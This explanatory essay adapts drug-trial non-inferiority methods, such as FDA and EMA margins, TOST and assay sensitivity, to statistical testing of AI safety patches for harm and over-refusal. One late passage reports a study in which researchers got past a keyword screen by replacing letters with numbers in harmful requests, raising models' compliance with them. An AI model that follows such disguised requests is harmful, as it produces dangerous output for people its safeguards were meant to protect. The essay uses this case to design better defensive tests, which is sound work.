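Requiring a patch to pass both tests makes it more likely that a good patch is rejected. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a good patch passes both only 64% of the time. For a joint power of 80%, each test needs about 89% power (the square root of 0.8), which takes about 31% more prompts under the sample-size formula. A calculation for clinical trials in *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives nearly the same increase, from 64 participants per group with one required outcome to 83 with two.

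In a drug trial, both outcomes usually come from the same patients, and the loss of statistical power is smaller if the outcomes tend to succeed or fail together. Tests of a patch don't have this advantage, because the developer measures harm and over-refusal on different prompts.

The two tests don't need equal power, however. If the true drop in harm is 5 points, the 500 harmful prompts already give about 97% power, so the helpfulness test needs only 83%. That takes about 2,000 harmless prompts if the patch causes no extra over-refusal. But if the patch truly raises over-refusal by 0.6 points, the helpfulness test has only a one in five chance of passing with those 2,000 prompts, and adding harmful prompts can't raise the chance of passing both tests above that.

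*Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* calls the effect of such requirements on trials "punitive" and suggests either relaxing the significance level or combining the outcomes in a single test. Combining them is reasonable when a drug should improve several symptoms. But safety patches that reduce harm tend to increase over-refusal, so a combined test could pass a patch that greatly reduced harm but made the model refuse far too many harmless requests.

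### After a pass on harm and a failure on helpfulness

The developer of the example patch can collect more data, narrow the patch or reject it. The evidence on harm is already strong, so the developer would only need more harmless prompts, as many as 11,800 in total if the true rise is 0.6 points. Adding prompts and stopping as soon as the interval falls below one point would make a bad patch more likely to pass, because each check gives it another chance. The developer can avoid this by using a new test set or by planning the repeated checks in advance.

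To narrow the patch, the developer starts with the 30 newly refused prompts. If most of them mention passwords, for example, the developer may be able to train the model to tell password theft from password recovery. Those prompts can no longer test the repair fairly, because they guided it. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, treat any repair after a failed test as a new attempt that needs new data. The developer also has to repeat the harm test on the repaired patch, since narrowing it may bring back some of the 35 unsafe answers.

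Rejecting the patch leaves the old version in use, which answers 12% of these prompts unsafely. That is a substantial drawback when the helpfulness result is only inconclusive. The observed rise of 0.6 points is below the margin, so collecting more data is the sensible first choice if the developer can obtain enough varied prompts. If the observed rise had been 1.5 points, more data would probably have confirmed the failure, and narrowing the patch would have been a better use of time.

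### What two thresholds leave out

Suppose patch A reduces the harm rate by 10 points and raises over-refusal by 1.1, while patch B reduces harm by 0.2 points and raises over-refusal by 0.9. With enough prompts to measure all four changes precisely, B passes and A fails, though most people would prefer A. This happens because two pass-or-fail thresholds don't account for how far a patch clears one and how narrowly it misses the other.

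The developer can reject patch B by requiring a minimum useful reduction in harm. The FDA notes that some vaccine trials have to show an effect of at least a certain size, and that the null hypothesis can include that minimum. With a minimum of 2 points, patch B fails and the example patch still passes on harm, because its interval starts at 2.4. Setting a minimum also requires more harmful prompts. If the true drop is 5 points, the developer needs about 280 for 80% power to show any reduction and about 790 to show one of more than 2 points.

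It is harder to write a rule that accepts Patch A. The rule could trade refusals against harms at a stated rate. A cruder option is to add a second route to acceptance beforehand, such as a margin of 1.5 points for any patch shown to reduce harm by at least 8 points. But a patch whose true effects fall just short of both routes could then have nearly a 5% chance of acceptance, so each test would have to run at the 1.25% level instead of 2.5%.

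Either approach has to be in place before the test, like the margin. If patch A fails a rule with a single margin, the developer should publish both intervals and reconsider the margin for future patches.

### Languages, topics and groups of users

A patch can pass an overall helpfulness test while making a model much less helpful to a small group. *HealMed* (2026) tested several models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those two languages accounted for 14 of its roughly 16 refusals in 3,600 responses. A patch that raised the refusal rate by two points in Zulu alone would raise the nine-language average by about 0.2 points, well within a one-point margin.

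The strictest remedy is to require every group to pass. Berger's argument still applies, so the developer does not have to tighten the tests as the number of groups grows. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that lowered the score of one group out of 32 by slightly more than the tolerance and improved the others. A gate that required non-inferiority in every group released this update 2.6% of the time, while a gate that blocked only statistically significant losses released it 99.7% of the time. The second gate's rate was 93% with a single group and rose with more groups because its correction for multiple tests made each loss harder to detect.

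Requiring every group to pass reduces statistical power. If a harmless patch has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten languages, independently, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment with a real model that recognised handwritten digits. They required each of the ten digits to pass and had at most 37 test examples of each. The gate rejected every proposed update, including updates from further training that had raised average accuracy.

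A compromise is to require the average to meet the real margin and each group to meet a looser limit. The table shows the number of harmless prompts needed for 80% power across ten equally weighted languages, assuming that 2.4% of outcomes differ between versions but the differences cancel out within each language.

| Rule | Prompts per language | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average within 1 point | 190 | 1,900 |
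| Average within 1 point, each language within 2 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Each language within 1 point | 3,800 | 38,000 |

The compromise needs both the two-point limit for each language and a test of the average. The limits alone would allow every language, and therefore the average, to lose 1.9 points, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the average separately if it must not fall. The looser limit will let some languages lose more than a point, but it will usually stop a patch that makes one of them nearly unusable, and a developer can realistically pay for the testing it requires.

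Even a looser limit is hard to meet when a group is small. With 400 prompts in a language, the Tango interval reaches 0.95 points if no outcome changes, and one new refusal raises it to 1.4. Drug trials that run in many countries have the same problem. *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging regional results descriptively against several criteria instead of testing each region formally, and generally deciding in advance which regions to pool. This requires far fewer participants, but it sets no limit on the risk of missing a loss in one region.

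Harm also varies by language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts per language. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of the English prompts and 7% of the Somali ones, though a failure to refuse isn't always a harmful answer, since the model may produce something useless. A patch tested only in English could therefore meet the harm criterion and still do nothing in Somali. Requiring a reduction in every language would fail a patch if the old version was already safe in one of them, so a better criterion is to require less harm overall and allow at most a small rise in any language.

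Niehaus and colleagues point out that results for subgroups can support separate decisions, such as approving a drug for women only. A developer could similarly release a patch only in the languages where it passed. Each language would then have its own 2.5% risk of false acceptance, and attackers could switch to a language that still had the old version.

### When the patch loosens a filter

For a patch meant to reduce over-refusal, the two tests change places. The developer has to show superiority on over-refusal and non-inferiority on harm:

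H₀: δ ≥ 0 or h ≥ m

H₁: δ < 0 and h < m

Here m is the margin for harm. A filter that blocks much less will refuse fewer harmless requests, so it usually passes the over-refusal test. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the harm test, and a loosened filter that increases harm by exactly m has close to the full 2.5% chance of acceptance.

A trial in patients with acute leukaemia has the same structure. Doctors give these patients preventive antifungal drugs, which cause side effects and encourage resistance. *Biomarker Driven Antifungal Stewardship (BioDriveAFS) in acute leukaemia* (Flett, Abdelatif and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to replace routine prevention with twice-weekly blood tests and show that this reduces drug use without worsening patients' quality of life. The main danger is a fungal infection that affects 4–11% of such patients and kills up to 30% of those infected.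 With 404 participants, at most about seven people in each group would die from it, too few for a useful comparison. Infections and deaths are therefore secondary outcomes, and the trial's formal test for harm is whether quality of life gets worse.

Harm tests for AI systems face the same shortage of events. With a margin small enough for severe harm, such as 0.1 percentage points, and a discordance rate of 0.5%, the developer needs about 39,000 harmful prompts for 80% power, assuming no true rise in harm. If the new filter blocks a subset of what the old one blocked and the model behind it is unchanged, harm can only stay the same or rise, so the developer should plan for more prompts. Harmful prompts are also harder to obtain than harmless ones, because an expert often has to write them and judge the answers.

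A harm rate also gives equal weight to a misleading political post and a working recipe for a pathogen. The FDA warns of a similar problem with outcomes that combine several events, where a treatment can improve the total while making the most serious component worse. It advises examining each component and, where deaths are too rare to serve as the main outcome, planning a separate analysis of them. A developer can likewise list severe answers separately and refuse to release the patch if testers confirm even one new severe answer. This condition can only make acceptance less likely, so it needs no statistical correction.

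Checking only for a significant rise in harm is especially risky when a patch must also preserve helpfulness. Khan and colleagues' system developed instructions not to refuse certain requests, to reduce over-refusal in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. When they applied the full set of safety instructions to GPT-5.3-Codex, which had no over-refusal to fix, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 13.3%. Ten answers became unsafe and four became safe (p = 0.18), so a developer checking only for a significant rise would have found none.

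Attackers can also adapt to a loosened filter. Later versions of Khan and colleagues' system screened requests for suspicious keywords and, if they found none, told the model that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. The researchers then disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with numbers, which defeated the screen. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of the disguised tasks without the system and 16% with it, and a second model's rate rose from 12% to 28%. Each percentage comes from only about 25 tasks, but the reason for the rise is clear: the system told the model to comply with requests that evaded the screen. A harm test for a loosened filter therefore needs new attacks aimed at the change itself, as well as those the old filter was built to stop.

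## How drug regulators set non-inferiority margins

Drug regulators have spent decades deciding how close one product has to be to another. Generic drugs are the simplest case. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, and its manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to about the same extent. Usually, healthy volunteers take both products on separate occasions, in random order, and researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in their blood and their total exposure over time. With new drugs, regulators also have to decide how much of an older drug's benefit a new one may lose, and the American and European agencies still disagree on some points.

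### Generic drugs and the origin of TOST

Until the 1980s, companies often argued that two products were alike by testing for a difference at the 5% level. They declared the products equivalent if they found no difference and estimated that the test had at least an 80% chance (its power) of detecting one large enough to matter. The power requirement ruled out studies that were far too small, such as the bleeding trial that enrolled 100 patients instead of 1,800.

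In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed that the power approach still had a serious flaw. The paper compared it with the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which leads to the same conclusions as a confidence-interval rule that Westlake, another statistician, had already recommended. In one example, 12 volunteers take both products, and the products count as equivalent if their averages differ by less than 20 units.

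| Observed difference | Standard error | Power approach | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Not shown | Equivalent |

With a standard error of 6, the difference of 10 is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the products pass under the power approach. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is highly significant and they fail, even though the study is better. The results under TOST are more sensible. The products fail in the imprecise study because the 90% interval, about −1 to 21, crosses the limit, and they pass in the precise study, where the interval is about 6 to 14.

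The power approach also left companies unsure of their risk of a false pass. Many assumed it was 5%, the level of the test, and others assumed it was 20%, because the required power was 80%. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum risk was about 6% in a study with 12 volunteers and nearly 12% in a much larger one, and that it would approach 20% as studies grew. In very precise studies the risk fell almost to zero, but good products failed too. In one such study, a product whose true difference was only 60% of the limit had almost no chance of passing. Under TOST it would have passed more than 90% of the time, with the risk of a false pass limited to 5%.

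TOST is hard to pass with a small study. In one of Schuirmann's examples, two identical products had less than a 25% chance of passing. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test, but it could declare equivalence even when the data provided almost no evidence for it. If the two one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, the combined p-value was the difference between them, 0.04, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

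Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be chosen by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" In 1992 the FDA recommended TOST for generic drugs. Its *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) explains that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages should usually lie between 80% and 125%. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, the result is the same whichever product comes first in the ratio. The limits reflect a clinical judgement that the regulator should keep products outside this range off the market. The whole interval must fit within the limits, so a generic whose observed average is 82% of the original drug's would need a very precise study to pass.

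*Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the FDA's guidance for generic manufacturers, still recommends having each volunteer take both products. Testers can likewise give both versions of a model the same prompts. For drugs whose blood levels vary by 30% or more within the same person, the agency recommends giving at least one of the products more than once, and it allows limits that depend on the measured variability. Repeating prompts would similarly separate a patch's effect from variation between runs. That variation would not justify a wider margin for over-refusal, though, because it averages out over many prompts and a real rise in refusals doesn't.

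Manufacturers must also report every such study of the same formulation, including those that failed. AI developers who test several candidate patches and publish the result for one don't have to report the others.

### Two margins for a new drug

Ideally, a company would compare a new drug with a placebo. But if an existing treatment prevents deaths, withholding it from half the patients is unethical, so the company compares the new drug with that treatment instead. If the new drug turns out to be slightly worse, the regulator needs to know whether it works at all and whether it works well enough.

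In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the FDA defines two margins, M1 and M2. M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug can be assumed to have in the new trial. If the new drug is worse than the existing drug by less than M1, it is still better than nothing. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that is clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1.

The FDA set a margin this way when it reviewed reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA used the lower limit as M1 and decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and the FDA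 approved the drug.

Drug companies disliked M2. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that meeting M1 should be enough. A drug tested against placebo only has to show an effect above zero, and EFSPI considered any choice of how much more to require subjective. Critics also objected that the law did not require new drugs to match old ones. The FDA replied by citing a 1995 policy statement that a new treatment must be as effective as approved ones when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is a dangerous contagious illness. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final guidance did not redefine M2 as the industry wanted.

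The FDA has the better argument, because if it is unethical to deny trial patients the existing drug's benefit, it makes little sense to approve a replacement that loses most of that benefit. EFSPI is right that M2 is a judgement, and the FDA treats it as one. The agency would rarely accept a trial that failed to rule out a loss of M1, because the new drug might then have no effect. But it may accept a trial that shows the new drug preserves 48% of the older drug's effect when the target was 50%.

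The FDA went further with the cancer drug Xeloda. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of the comparator's effect on survival, but the other could only rule out a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed its 50% criterion because it had two trials. It also considered that tumours responded more often to Xeloda than to the comparator, and that the two drugs were chemically very similar.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency disagree on how to set M2. The FDA says that preserving half the older drug's effect has become usual in heart trials, partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. The European agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) rejects a small study as a reason for a wide margin, because the size of a difference that matters to patients does not depend on the size of the study. It also objects to defining the margin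 as a fraction of the older drug's effect. If the older drug saves 40 lives per 100 patients, a margin of half its effect would allow a new drug to save 20 fewer, which is a large loss.

The FDA's approach gets more drugs tested, but its margins may reflect how large a trial the company could afford as well as what is acceptable for patients. Readers of a European result can assume the margin is based on patients alone. A developer who publishes a two-point margin for over-refusal should likewise say whether users could tolerate two extra refusals per 100 requests or whether the test set was too small for a stricter margin.

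### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The new trial has no placebo group, so its data alone can't show how much better the new drug is than a placebo. Statisticians have to combine those data with results from past trials of the older drug. The European Medicines Agency works through an example in the draft guideline it released in November 2025.

Suppose past trials found that the older drug beat placebo by 13 points on a health scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. In the fixed-margin method, the statistician takes the cautious end of that interval, 10, as the largest possible margin. A margin that large could allow a new drug that works no better than placebo, so the company might decide to preserve at least 60% of the older drug's effect. The margin is then 40% of 10, or 4 points.

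In the example, the company then runs its trial, and the new drug does 5 points better than the older one, with a 95% interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better. Since the trial has ruled out a loss of 4 points, the new drug passes. The FDA calls this the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval to set the margin and another to test the new drug against it.

The synthesis method puts both sources of data into a single calculation. Let T, C and P stand for the average results with the new drug, the older drug and placebo. The effect of the new drug compared with placebo is

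T − P = (T − C) + (C − P)

The new trial's estimate of T − C is 5 points, with a standard error of 3.06, and the past trials' estimate of C − P is 13 points, with a standard error of 1.53. Adding the two estimates gives the new drug's effect, T − P, as about 18 points. Because the estimates are independent, the standard error of their sum is √(3.06² + 1.53²), or 3.42, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from 11.3 to 24.7 points.

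To show that the new drug preserves at least 60% of the older drug's effect, the statistician has to show that T − P is more than 0.6 × (C − P). Rearranged, the condition is

(T − C) + 0.4 × (C − P) > 0

The estimate is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 16.3. The interval lies above zero, so the new drug passes here too.

The fixed-margin method is stricter because it uses the cautious end of both intervals, which has the same effect as adding the two standard errors together (4.59) instead of combining them as above (3.42). If the new drug had done 1.5 points better than the older one, with the same standard error, the lower end of its interval would be −4.5, and the drug would fail with a margin of 4. Under the synthesis method, the lower end for the 60% condition would be about 0.6, which is above zero, so the drug would pass.

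The FDA recommends the stricter method for M1, where a mistake could mean approving a useless drug, and accepts synthesis for M2. It treats the extra strictness as an allowance for the past trials being slightly out of date. The European Medicines Agency notes that nobody knows the size of this allowance in advance, because it depends on the new trial's precision. The agency might accept synthesis for showing that a drug beats placebo if the company justifies it well. It does not consider synthesis suitable for a clinically chosen margin, because the method preserves a percentage of an effect without specifying a loss in points.

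Ximelagatran, a drug meant to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, failed by either method. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin, the standard treatment, with placebo. In the pooled results, patients on warfarin had about 36% as many strokes and related events as patients on placebo, with an upper confidence limit of 52.7%. At that limit, going without warfarin would multiply the risk by 1 / 0.527, or about 1.9, which became M1. The FDA set M2 at half of this on a logarithmic scale, or 1.38.

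In the new trial, the risk was 1.39 times as high with ximelagatran as with warfarin, and the 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 2.12. Ximelagatran therefore failed to meet M2, and the trial did not even rule out that it was no better than placebo. Yet ximelagatran was not significantly worse than warfarin, because the interval includes 1.

### Trials that cannot detect a difference

These methods depend on the older drug having worked in the new trial. If the patients had an illness that neither drug could treat, the drugs would look equally good and the new one would pass. A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a real difference between treatments. Finding that one drug is better demonstrates assay sensitivity, but finding that two drugs perform alike does not, because both may have worked or neither may have. Since 1985, FDA regulations have required companies reporting such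 a result to explain why they believe the drugs were effective in the study.

Carelessness can help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial, because the groups tend to look more alike when patients skip their pills, drop out or receive the wrong diagnosis. The same mistakes usually make a drug fail a trial meant to show that it is better. Statisticians can seldom correct for them afterwards.

Well-conducted trials in depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo. If a trial in one of these conditions has no placebo group, similar results for two drugs are only weak evidence that either works. The European Medicines Agency recommends against non-inferiority trials without a placebo group when assay sensitivity, the trial's ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, is doubtful from the start. It also asks companies to plan in the protocol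 how they will assess assay sensitivity, for example by comparing the older drug's results, the types of patients and the amount of missing data with those in past trials.

The margin also relies on the constancy assumption, which is that the older drug still works as well as it did in the trials used to set the margin. This assumption can fail as medicine changes. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Patients now also take newer drugs, and the FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when added to those. A margin based on the old trials might be larger than the whole effect ACE inhibitors have today.

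It also matters whether the statistician expresses the drug's effect in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose a drug always prevents a quarter of treatment failures. If 80% of patients on placebo fail, the drug lowers that to 60%, a benefit of 20 points. If better general care has brought failures on placebo down to 20%, the drug lowers them to 15%, a benefit of 5 points. A 20-point margin taken from the old trials would then be four times the drug's whole effect. Deaths among heart attack patients on placebo fell across the streptokinase trials, so after reteplase the FDA switched to relative margins for similar drugs.

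Sometimes the evidence does not support any margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In the five smaller ones, fewer patients died on aspirin, but in the largest the death rate was 10.9% on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The pooled result was compatible with anything from a 31% reduction in deaths to an 8% increase. The FDA concluded that companies could not use aspirin as the comparator in non-inferiority trials for this use. Excluding the largest trial would have allowed a margin, but the agency saw no scientific reason to exclude it.

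### The European draft of 2025

The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* would replace its 2005 guideline and an older text on switching between superiority and non-inferiority. The consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency's page still listed the text as a draft in August.

The agency now asks companies to state exactly what a non-inferiority comparison is meant to show. The aim may be to show absolute efficacy, meaning that the new drug is better than placebo, even if it is less effective than the comparator. The margin for this comes from past trials, like M1, and is usually set smaller than the full effect found in those trials as a safeguard. The aim may instead be to show relative efficacy, meaning that the new drug is not worse than the comparator by more than a clinically acceptable amount. For this,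 the company has to justify the margin with evidence about patients, such as other trials in which clinicians judged a difference irrelevant. The agency expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In 2005 it also suggested surveying doctors about which differences they considered unimportant, using questions that didn't push them towards large values.

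A company may instead want to show non-inferior safety, meaning that a drug does not raise the risk of a side effect by more than an acceptable margin compared with another drug, placebo or no treatment. The FDA's 2016 guidance does not cover this use, though regulators have applied such margins to the heart risks of diabetes drugs.

The company must always set the margin before the trial. It can rarely reinterpret a failed superiority trial as a non-inferiority trial afterwards, because it probably set no suitable margin and may have run the trial in a way that hid differences. Since 2005, the agency has refused to accept a margin merely because a trial can meet it, on the grounds that such a margin gives a false impression of how much confidence the evidence deserves. Regulators sometimes approve drugs on weak evidence, but the agency wants them to know when they are doing so.

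The largest change in the European agency's 2025 draft concerns new drugs that may be slightly less effective than old ones but safer or easier to take. In 2005 the agency said that a company expecting a safety advantage could probably justify a wider efficacy margin. In the draft, the agency no longer accepts an assumed advantage as an argument for a wider margin when the company is planning the trial. The FDA still allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects.

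Regulators may accept a modest loss of efficacy if the trial demonstrates a meaningful advantage elsewhere, and they can weigh the loss against the advantage once they have the results. The agency advises companies to name the expected advantage in the protocol and test it as a separate endpoint. If the two drugs are likely to have different strengths, the company should show that the new drug beats placebo and then that it has the claimed advantage over the older drug, instead of widening the margin for relative efficacy. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee approval, because regulators still judge the benefits and risks as a whole.

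This change is sensible because a company that widens the margin for an expected benefit keeps the wider margin even if the benefit never appears. Testing the benefit separately prevents that but leaves more to the regulator's discretion after the trial.

### Applying the rules to a safety patch

An ordinary safety patch resembles a drug given to patients who would otherwise get no treatment. The old model is the untreated group, the reduction in harm is the drug's effect, and extra refusals are a side effect. The developer can test both effects directly against the old model, so it needs no synthesis of past trials, no assumption about placebo and no M1. The margin for over-refusal corresponds to the acceptable increase in risk in a non-inferiority test of a drug's safety.

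The comparison is also cleaner than in most drug trials. A volunteer who takes two drugs needs time for the first to leave the body, but a developer can run the old and patched models on the same prompts on the same day. The developer must rerun the old model for this to work. If the developer uses the old model's score from six months ago, the prompts, grading or surrounding software may have changed since then, so the comparison again depends on the constancy assumption.

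Loosening a filter is more like replacing an effective drug with a gentler one, so M1 is useful here. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of harmful prompts with no filter, and to 2% with the old filter. M1, the filter's whole effect, is then 8 percentage points, and with a margin that large, a new filter that does nothing could pass. Preserving half the effect, as heart trials do, would let the harm rate rise from 2% to 6%, which illustrates the European objection to defining margins as a fraction of the effect. A developer who could tolerate a rise of only half a point should use that as the margin, whatever share of the effect it preserves.

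The developer can measure the filter's effect by testing the model with no filter, the old filter and the new one on the same prompts. The European Medicines Agency considers such a three-group design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify with patients, because some must take a placebo. Running an unfiltered model in a secure test environment harms nobody, and it shows whether the test can distinguish a good filter from a bad one. If the unfiltered model gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of the prompts, the old filter would appear to do almost nothing, and a pass for the new filter would be weak evidence that it works. Constancy remains a concern because attackers change their methods, so a filter may work less well on next year's attacks.

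Helpfulness tests need assay sensitivity too. Prompts that no version would refuse can't reveal over-refusal. Saturated AI test sets, on which every model scores near the maximum, have a related problem. The developer can check for this by including a version known to refuse too much, such as the old model with an overly strict system prompt. If the test doesn't detect the extra refusals in that version, it could miss them in the patched version as well.

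The European agency's warning about extra medication has a close parallel in AI. If patients on a weaker drug take more painkillers to compensate, the two groups may report similar pain, and the weaker drug may pass the non-inferiority test. Similarly, AI users may rephrase a refused request until the model answers. If a developer counts only whether users eventually got an answer, a patched model that makes them ask three times can look as helpful as the old one. The developer should therefore count refusals of the first request, or at least report how many attempts users needed.

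The agency's rule on trade-offs applies only partly to AI patches. Developers who expect a patch to prevent a lot of harm will want a wider margin for over-refusal, and the agency's reasoning is a good argument against granting it in advance. But its advice to show absolute efficacy and then the claimed advantage would protect users very little, because almost any patched model is more helpful than no model. Helpfulness therefore needs a margin relative to the unpatched model. Weighing the results afterwards is also less reliable when developers judge their own patches than when a drug company has to persuade a regulator. A rule written in advance that allows a wider margin only for patches shown to reduce harm a great deal leaves less room for wishful thinking. It also seems to meet the agency's main objection, because the developer has to demonstrate the benefit to get the wider margin.

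Margins are hardest to set for deaths and other irreversible harm. In 2005 the European agency acknowledged that naming an acceptable number of extra deaths is ethically very difficult, but it did not want to block every drug that was only as good as the old one. For extreme cases it suggested testing whether the new drug is better, at a looser significance level than 5%. For example, if an 85% confidence interval for the benefit just touches zero, the company has shown superiority at the 15% level. This test implies a margin that no one has to state, and a drug that looks worse than the old one will almost always fail it.

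A developer could test a retrained model this way on requests about biological weapons, because the new version might be safer than the old one. The method would not suit a filter that the developer has only loosened, because it cannot be safer than the original. For such a filter, the developer would have to state how much extra risk is acceptable or add another safeguard that could make the whole system safer than before.

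## Disputes over margins in antibiotic and diabetes drug trials

The FDA has twice set numerical margins for a whole class of drugs and later abandoned them. In 1992 it gave antibiotic companies margins that depended on the cure rate. These were too easy to meet in some illnesses, because nobody knew how much good the older drugs did, and the FDA dropped them about nine years later. In 2008 it limited the extra heart risk that a new diabetes drug could carry. This rule required very large trials, which did not find the extra heart attacks and strokes that had worried the agency, and the FDA withdrew it in 2020.

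### Margins that followed the cure rate

Most antibiotic trials compare a new drug with an older one instead of a placebo. The 1992 rule based the margin on the cure rate of whichever drug did better in the trial. The last column shows what each margin allowed when the older drug's cure rate was at the bottom of its band.

| Cure rate in the trial | Margin | Tolerated rise in treatment failures |
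|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 10 points | From 10% to 20% |
| 80–89% | 15 points | From 20% to 35% |
| 70–79% | 20 points | From 30% to 50% |

European regulators proposed a simpler rule in 1997, with a margin of 10 points throughout and possibly less where cure rates were very high.

Because the cure rate came from the trial itself, chance could change the margin. Suppose the older drug truly cures 91% of patients and the new one 81%. The margin is 10 points, so the new drug should pass only about 2.5% of the time. But with 160 patients per group, the older drug cures fewer than 90% in more than a quarter of trials, which widens the margin to 15 points. Overall, the new drug passes about one time in seven.

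The rule also required the confidence interval to reach above zero, so a drug failed if it was significantly worse by any amount. A large trial with an interval from 1 to 4 points worse would fail, while a small one with an interval from 9 points worse to 1 point better would pass. The FDA's old power approach to generic drugs had the same flaw.

The FDA announced in its revised *Clinical Development and Labeling of Anti-Infective Drug Products* that the sliding scale was "no longer in use". It encouraged companies to propose and justify their own margins, and said that detailed advice was under development. The agency published its first general guidance on non-inferiority trials as a draft in March 2010.

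### Ketek and the unknown benefit of older drugs

The FDA approved the antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, in April 2004 on the basis of non-inferiority trials. The approval covered mild to moderate pneumonia caught outside hospital, bacterial sinusitis, and bacterial flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. After reports of liver damage, the agency strengthened the liver warning in June 2006. On 12 February 2007, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)* (2007), it removed sinusitis and bronchitis from the approved uses but left the drug on the market for pneumonia. It also told patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, not to take Ketek.

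Safety was the immediate reason for the change, so a bad margin does not fully explain it. But the FDA had to weigh the risks against a benefit, and the trials gave little evidence of one for sinusitis and bronchitis. FDAnews' *FDA Limits Use, Strengthens Warnings on Ketek Labeling* reported that John Jenkins, who ran the agency's Office of New Drugs, called these illnesses "generally non-serious, and often self-limited", meaning that many patients recover without any drug.

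If 75% of sinusitis patients recover untreated and 80% recover on an older antibiotic, the antibiotic's benefit is 5 points. With a 15-point margin and 300 patients per group, a placebo would then pass more than 80% of the time. When the antibiotic's true benefit is unknown, nobody can say whether a margin of 15 points, or even of 3, separates a useful drug from a useless one. A larger trial would not help, because it would only measure the difference between the two drugs more precisely.

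The FDA accepted this reasoning in its draft *Antibacterial Drug Products* (2007), published eight months after the Ketek decision. The agency could not define a margin for sinusitis because no one had reliably established how much better antibiotics were than placebo. It expected the same problem with ear infections and flare-ups of bronchitis, and recommended trials designed to show that the new drug was better, perhaps by comparing how quickly patients improved. It also warned that trial designs it had formally agreed on with companies might no longer be acceptable.

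Pneumonia was different because there was at least some evidence from untreated patients. An FDA panel proposed a 10-point margin after agreeing that incomplete data from trials in the early 1900s could establish a treatment effect, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Panel Offers Specifics For Revised CAP Trial Guidance, No Big Changes*. The panel disagreed about whether a trial could use any outcome other than death. That is a serious limitation, because a margin for deaths is little help in setting one for symptoms, such as a cough that lasts more than two weeks.

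Other treatments can also hide a difference between two drugs. In a trial of the antibiotic doripenem, at least 39 of the 109 patients cured in the doripenem group had received it as their only antibiotic for two days or less, according to a talk by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming (2012). Many patients also took other antibiotics, which could have cured them. Separately, The Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel Deems Non-inferiority Trials For J&J's Doribax Inferior* reported that an FDA panel voted 10 to 3 that a 20-point margin for doripenem was not scientifically justifiable.

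### An audit of the margins

Several members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to examine the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new kinds of drug submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. Of these, 43 included such trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly on that evidence. Twelve of the 18 were for antimicrobial drugs. Most of the margins were between 5 and 20 percentage points, and 10 was the most common.

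The FDA disagreed with the company's margin, or with the reasons for it, in three of the 18 cases, but approved the drugs after looking at the data in other ways. For Noxafil, an antifungal drug, the company had not adequately explained its 15-point margin. But one trial showed that Noxafil was better than the older drug, and the other that it was at most 3 points worse, so the choice of margin made little difference.

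Another nine applications included non-inferiority trials that the FDA considered poorly designed. Some used an unsuitable comparator, and some had a margin that the company had calculated or justified badly. The FDA had raised its concerns with every company, on average about 30 months before it applied. The agency eventually approved seven of the nine drugs on other evidence, such as trials against placebo.

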